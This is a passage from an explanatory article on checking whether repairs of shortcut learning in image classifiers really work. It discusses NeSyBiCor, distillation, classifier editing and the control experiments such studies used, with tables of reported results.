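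| What the kernel responds to | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Similarity to "tag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag at the lower left | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Hoof at the lower left | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tag at the upper right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty would discourage the hoof kernel as much as the tag kernel, and would not affect a tag in the opposite corner. Similarly, a penalty on "sky" discourages activity near the top of the picture, whatever is there. If this penalty improved the network, that would suggest that something in that area had been misleading, but not necessarily the sky.

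### What changed in the rules

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyBiCor on six small sets of classes from Places, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test pictures per class. Before retraining, in the rules for desert roads and streets, one rule for "desert road" used `sky1`. After retraining, no rule mentioned sky, and the only kernel that counted in favour of "desert road" was `ground1_road1`.

The table shows each figure before and after retraining. The last column gives the share of training pictures for which the rules used an undesired concept.

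| Classes | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rule-set size | Undesired concept used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% | 41 → 11 | 66% → 47% |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 91% → 93% | 93% → 86% | 23 → 9 | 36% → 1% |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 79% → 74% | 82% → 78% | 51 → 24 | 67% → 29% |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 92% → 93% | 92% → 88% | 23 → 6 | 11% → 0% |
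| Desert road, street | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% | 10 → 4 | 46% → 0% |
| Desert road, highway | 86% → 86% | 91% → 77% | 27 → 6 | 46% → 36% |
| Average | 89% → 87% | 90% → 83% | 29 → 10 | 45% → 19% |

The new rules use the undesired concepts much less, and their average accuracy hardly fell, though this is the accuracy of the rules rather than of the network.

The 8-point drop for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens is hard to interpret. Removing a shortcut usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures, because the shortcut predicts the label there. Removing a useful feature does too, and Padalkar and colleagues warn that accuracy would fall if a user listed beds as undesired for bedrooms. They suggest that a network with lower accuracy on these pictures might do better on pictures from another source. Testing on such pictures would be most relevant, but all their test pictures came from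 Places.

### Checking the repair with the same extractor

In a short workshop paper, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues concluded from the missing sky predicate that few or none of the kernels still represented sky or buildings. They kept the same check in the published version of the paper (2025), where they used the rules extracted after retraining to validate the method.

Checking the repair with the same extractor used for the diagnosis is circular. The new rules for desert roads and streets contain only four literals, and a sky kernel could still affect the network's output without appearing in them.

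The fall in fidelity makes this more of a concern. For desert roads and highways, the share of pictures for which the rules used an undesired concept fell by 10 points, but the share on which the rules and the network disagree rose by 14 points, from 9% to 23%. The network may still use the sky on pictures where the rules no longer match its output. The comparison is rough because the first share comes from training pictures and the second from test pictures. The result for desert roads and streets is more convincing, because fidelity fell by only one point while the use of undesired concepts fell from 46% to zero.

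The count also depends on the kernels' names. Padalkar and colleagues note that `sand1_road1` would be a better name for `ground1_road1`, but their annotations didn't allow it. If a kernel responded to the line where sand meets sky but was named after the ground, the count would include it as repaired.

### Would other retraining have done the same?

Padalkar and colleagues take the shorter rule sets as a sign that the kernels had become more focused, ideally on the desired concepts. But shorter rule sets are poor evidence that the correction worked as intended, because Elite BackProp, which doesn't target any concept, had already cut NeSyFOLD's rule sets by 70%, about as much as NeSyBiCor did. The table compares the corrected network with the original. A fairer comparison would be with a copy of the network retrained for the same 50 passes without the new term.

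Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks*, included a partial control of this kind. They started from the chest X-ray rules in which a clinician had replaced the collarbone kernels and an unexplained kernel. They then trained a smaller network, the "student", to imitate parts of the original, the "teacher". This is called distillation:

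1. Give the student the teacher's design, plus an extra layer with only four kernels, one for each kernel in the revised rules. All the information about the picture has to pass through this layer. The student has 14.7 million adjustable numbers, compared with the teacher's 33.6 million.
2. Train it to give the same answers as the teacher and to make its four kernels active in the same places as the four chosen kernels in the teacher.
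3. Extract rules from the student.

Ngan and colleagues call the process a neural-symbolic cycle because it goes from a network to rules and back to a network. For comparison, they trained another student on the teacher's outputs alone.

| Network | Correct on 80 validation pictures |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 74 (92.5%) |
| Student trained on answers and kernels | 74 (92.5%) |
| Student trained on answers only | 70 (87.5%) |

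The chosen kernels seem to have helped, but the students' scores differ by only four pictures. Even if their results differed on no other pictures, chance alone would favor the same student on all four one time in eight. The better student also did no better than the teacher, which still had the suspect kernels.

The student trained on answers alone had kernels that were mainly active near the heart and the hila, although nothing in its training directed it to those areas. Either the narrow layer was enough to move it away from the collarbones, or the teacher had never depended on them much. The second possibility would count against the diagnosis.

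Copying the teacher's answers is also an odd way to remove a shortcut. If the teacher answered "effusion" because of how a patient was positioned, training rewarded the student for giving the same answer. Both students agreed with the teacher on 99.3% of the 400 training pictures, or all but about three.

The cycle didn't preserve the rules the clinician had approved either. The rules extracted from the student mostly used the heart and upper mediastinum kernels. In further experiments, Ngan and colleagues combined kernels from two teachers and trained students on the correct labels instead. Replacing the heart kernel with one from the second teacher gave 75 correct answers out of 80, and adding a kernel for the windpipe gave 72. All these students got every training picture right, so they can be compared only on the small validation set.

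### Editing a prediction rule directly

An earlier approach changes a single layer instead of retraining the whole network. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, treat a layer as a kind of lookup table that turns an input pattern, the key, into an output pattern, the value. To make a network treat snowy roads like ordinary ones, they proceed as follows:

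1. Take a picture of a police van on a road, and make a copy in which snow covers the road.
2. Record the layer's input for the snowy copy (the key) and its output for the original (the value).
3. Adjust the layer's weights $W$ so that the snowy key produces the ordinary value.

They allow only a restricted change to the weights:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

Here $d$ is the main direction of the snowy keys, $C$ describes how other keys vary, and training adjusts only $\Lambda$. For any input $k$, the layer's output before any further processing changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}d)\cdot k$. The output therefore changes very little for inputs that have little in common with the snowy keys.

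Santurkar and colleagues tested this on real photographs from Flickr, with about 20 snowy pictures for each of six classes, including school buses and fire trucks, and nine for traffic lights. The edit used only the one police van, yet it reduced errors across several other classes, while fine-tuning (ordinary training) on the same example did not. On 246 ImageNet test pictures containing snow, the edit lowered accuracy only from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three pictures.

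Their other test involved a clear shortcut. A classifier based on CLIP labelled household objects "iPod" when someone attached a piece of paper with that word on it. The researchers photographed six objects on their own, with blank paper attached, and with the word attached. Blank paper didn't fool the classifier, so the word caused the mistakes, not the paper. All the mistakes disappeared after an edit that made the network treat the word as a blank area.

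The photographs had already established the diagnosis, so the repair added little evidence. But Santurkar and colleagues' larger experiments suggest that a repair is better evidence when it also helps classes it wasn't based on. They used style transfer, which repaints part of a picture with a new texture, to create many cases such as cars with wooden wheels. Edits based on three pictures from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning helped the class it used but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others. If wooden wheels are the problem, a repair based on cars should also help with scooters. A gain limited to cars could just mean that the network now answers "car" more often.

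Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Edit at your own risk*, that edits nearly always made networks less accurate on altered pictures, such as blurred ones. They also tried a simpler edit that made a similarly restricted change without relying on the lookup-table theory of how the layer stores a concept. From its results, they concluded that some of the success of rewriting comes from restricting the change. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm that theory.

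More recent methods edit networks in other ways. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) changes how a network handles a whole class. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) treats the pictures with a spurious feature as a hidden subclass and suppresses it by changing one weight. Its reported results match or beat those of other leading methods. If changing one weight fixes the expected mistakes, the improvement has fewer other possible explanations than it would after 50 passes of retraining, because the rest of the network stays the same.

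### One shortcut replaced by another

Fine-tuning also corrected many of the "iPod" mistakes, but some of the fine-tuned networks associated the word "iPod" with the class of the training example. If that example was a teapot, the network treated the word as evidence for "teapot". A tester who counted only how often the network wrongly answered "iPod" would have considered the repair a success.

Padalkar and colleagues expect similar problems with NeSyBiCor. If the penalty drives kernels away from clear sky, some may learn to detect dense clouds instead, and new undesired concepts may appear. They therefore extract rules again during retraining, but this catches a replacement only if it appears in the rules under a name on the list. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing one shortcut increases dependence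 on others.

A horse classifier that stopped using the tag might rely more on hurdles and other show-ring scenery. Its accuracy on untagged horses could still improve, because many of those pictures also show hurdles. The diagnosis that the network relied on the tag would have been correct, but the repaired network would still not recognise horses by the animal itself.

### Controls

The most important control is to retrain a copy of the network in the same way without the correction. A tester can also retrain a copy with a penalty on a feature that nobody suspects. Invented results for the horse classifier might look like this:

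| Version of the network | Accuracy on untagged horses |
|---|---|
| Original | 60% |
| Retrained without a penalty | 72% |
| Retrained with a penalty on grass | 73% |
| Retrained with a penalty on the tag | 90% |

About 12 points of the 30-point improvement come from extra training, and only the remaining 17 or 18 support the diagnosis. A network that answered "horse" more often would improve on these pictures too, so the tester should also include tagged pictures without horses.

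Another control is to test the model on pictures where the shortcut is missing or misleading. CLEVR-Hans includes such pictures, so Stammer and colleagues could use them to check their users' corrections.

Finally, a second method that doesn't use the extractor should confirm the repair. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a suitable one, which uses an image generator to add only the suspected feature to a picture. For example, adding graffiti alone significantly raised a network's confidence in "freight car". A tester could do this before and after a repair to check that the effect is present at first and much weaker afterward.

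The repair studies used these controls to different degrees:

| Study | Retraining for comparison | Pictures where the feature is missing or misleading | Check that doesn't use the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padalkar and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Ngan and colleagues | student trained on answers only | no | accuracy on 80 ordinary pictures |
| Santurkar and colleagues | fine-tuning on the same example | yes | yes, the network's answers on photographs |

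Even with all three controls, a repair is only indirect evidence about the original network, so erasing the suspected feature is the better test where possible. A repair is more useful as evidence when the feature is hard to edit convincingly, such as a patient's position in an X-ray.
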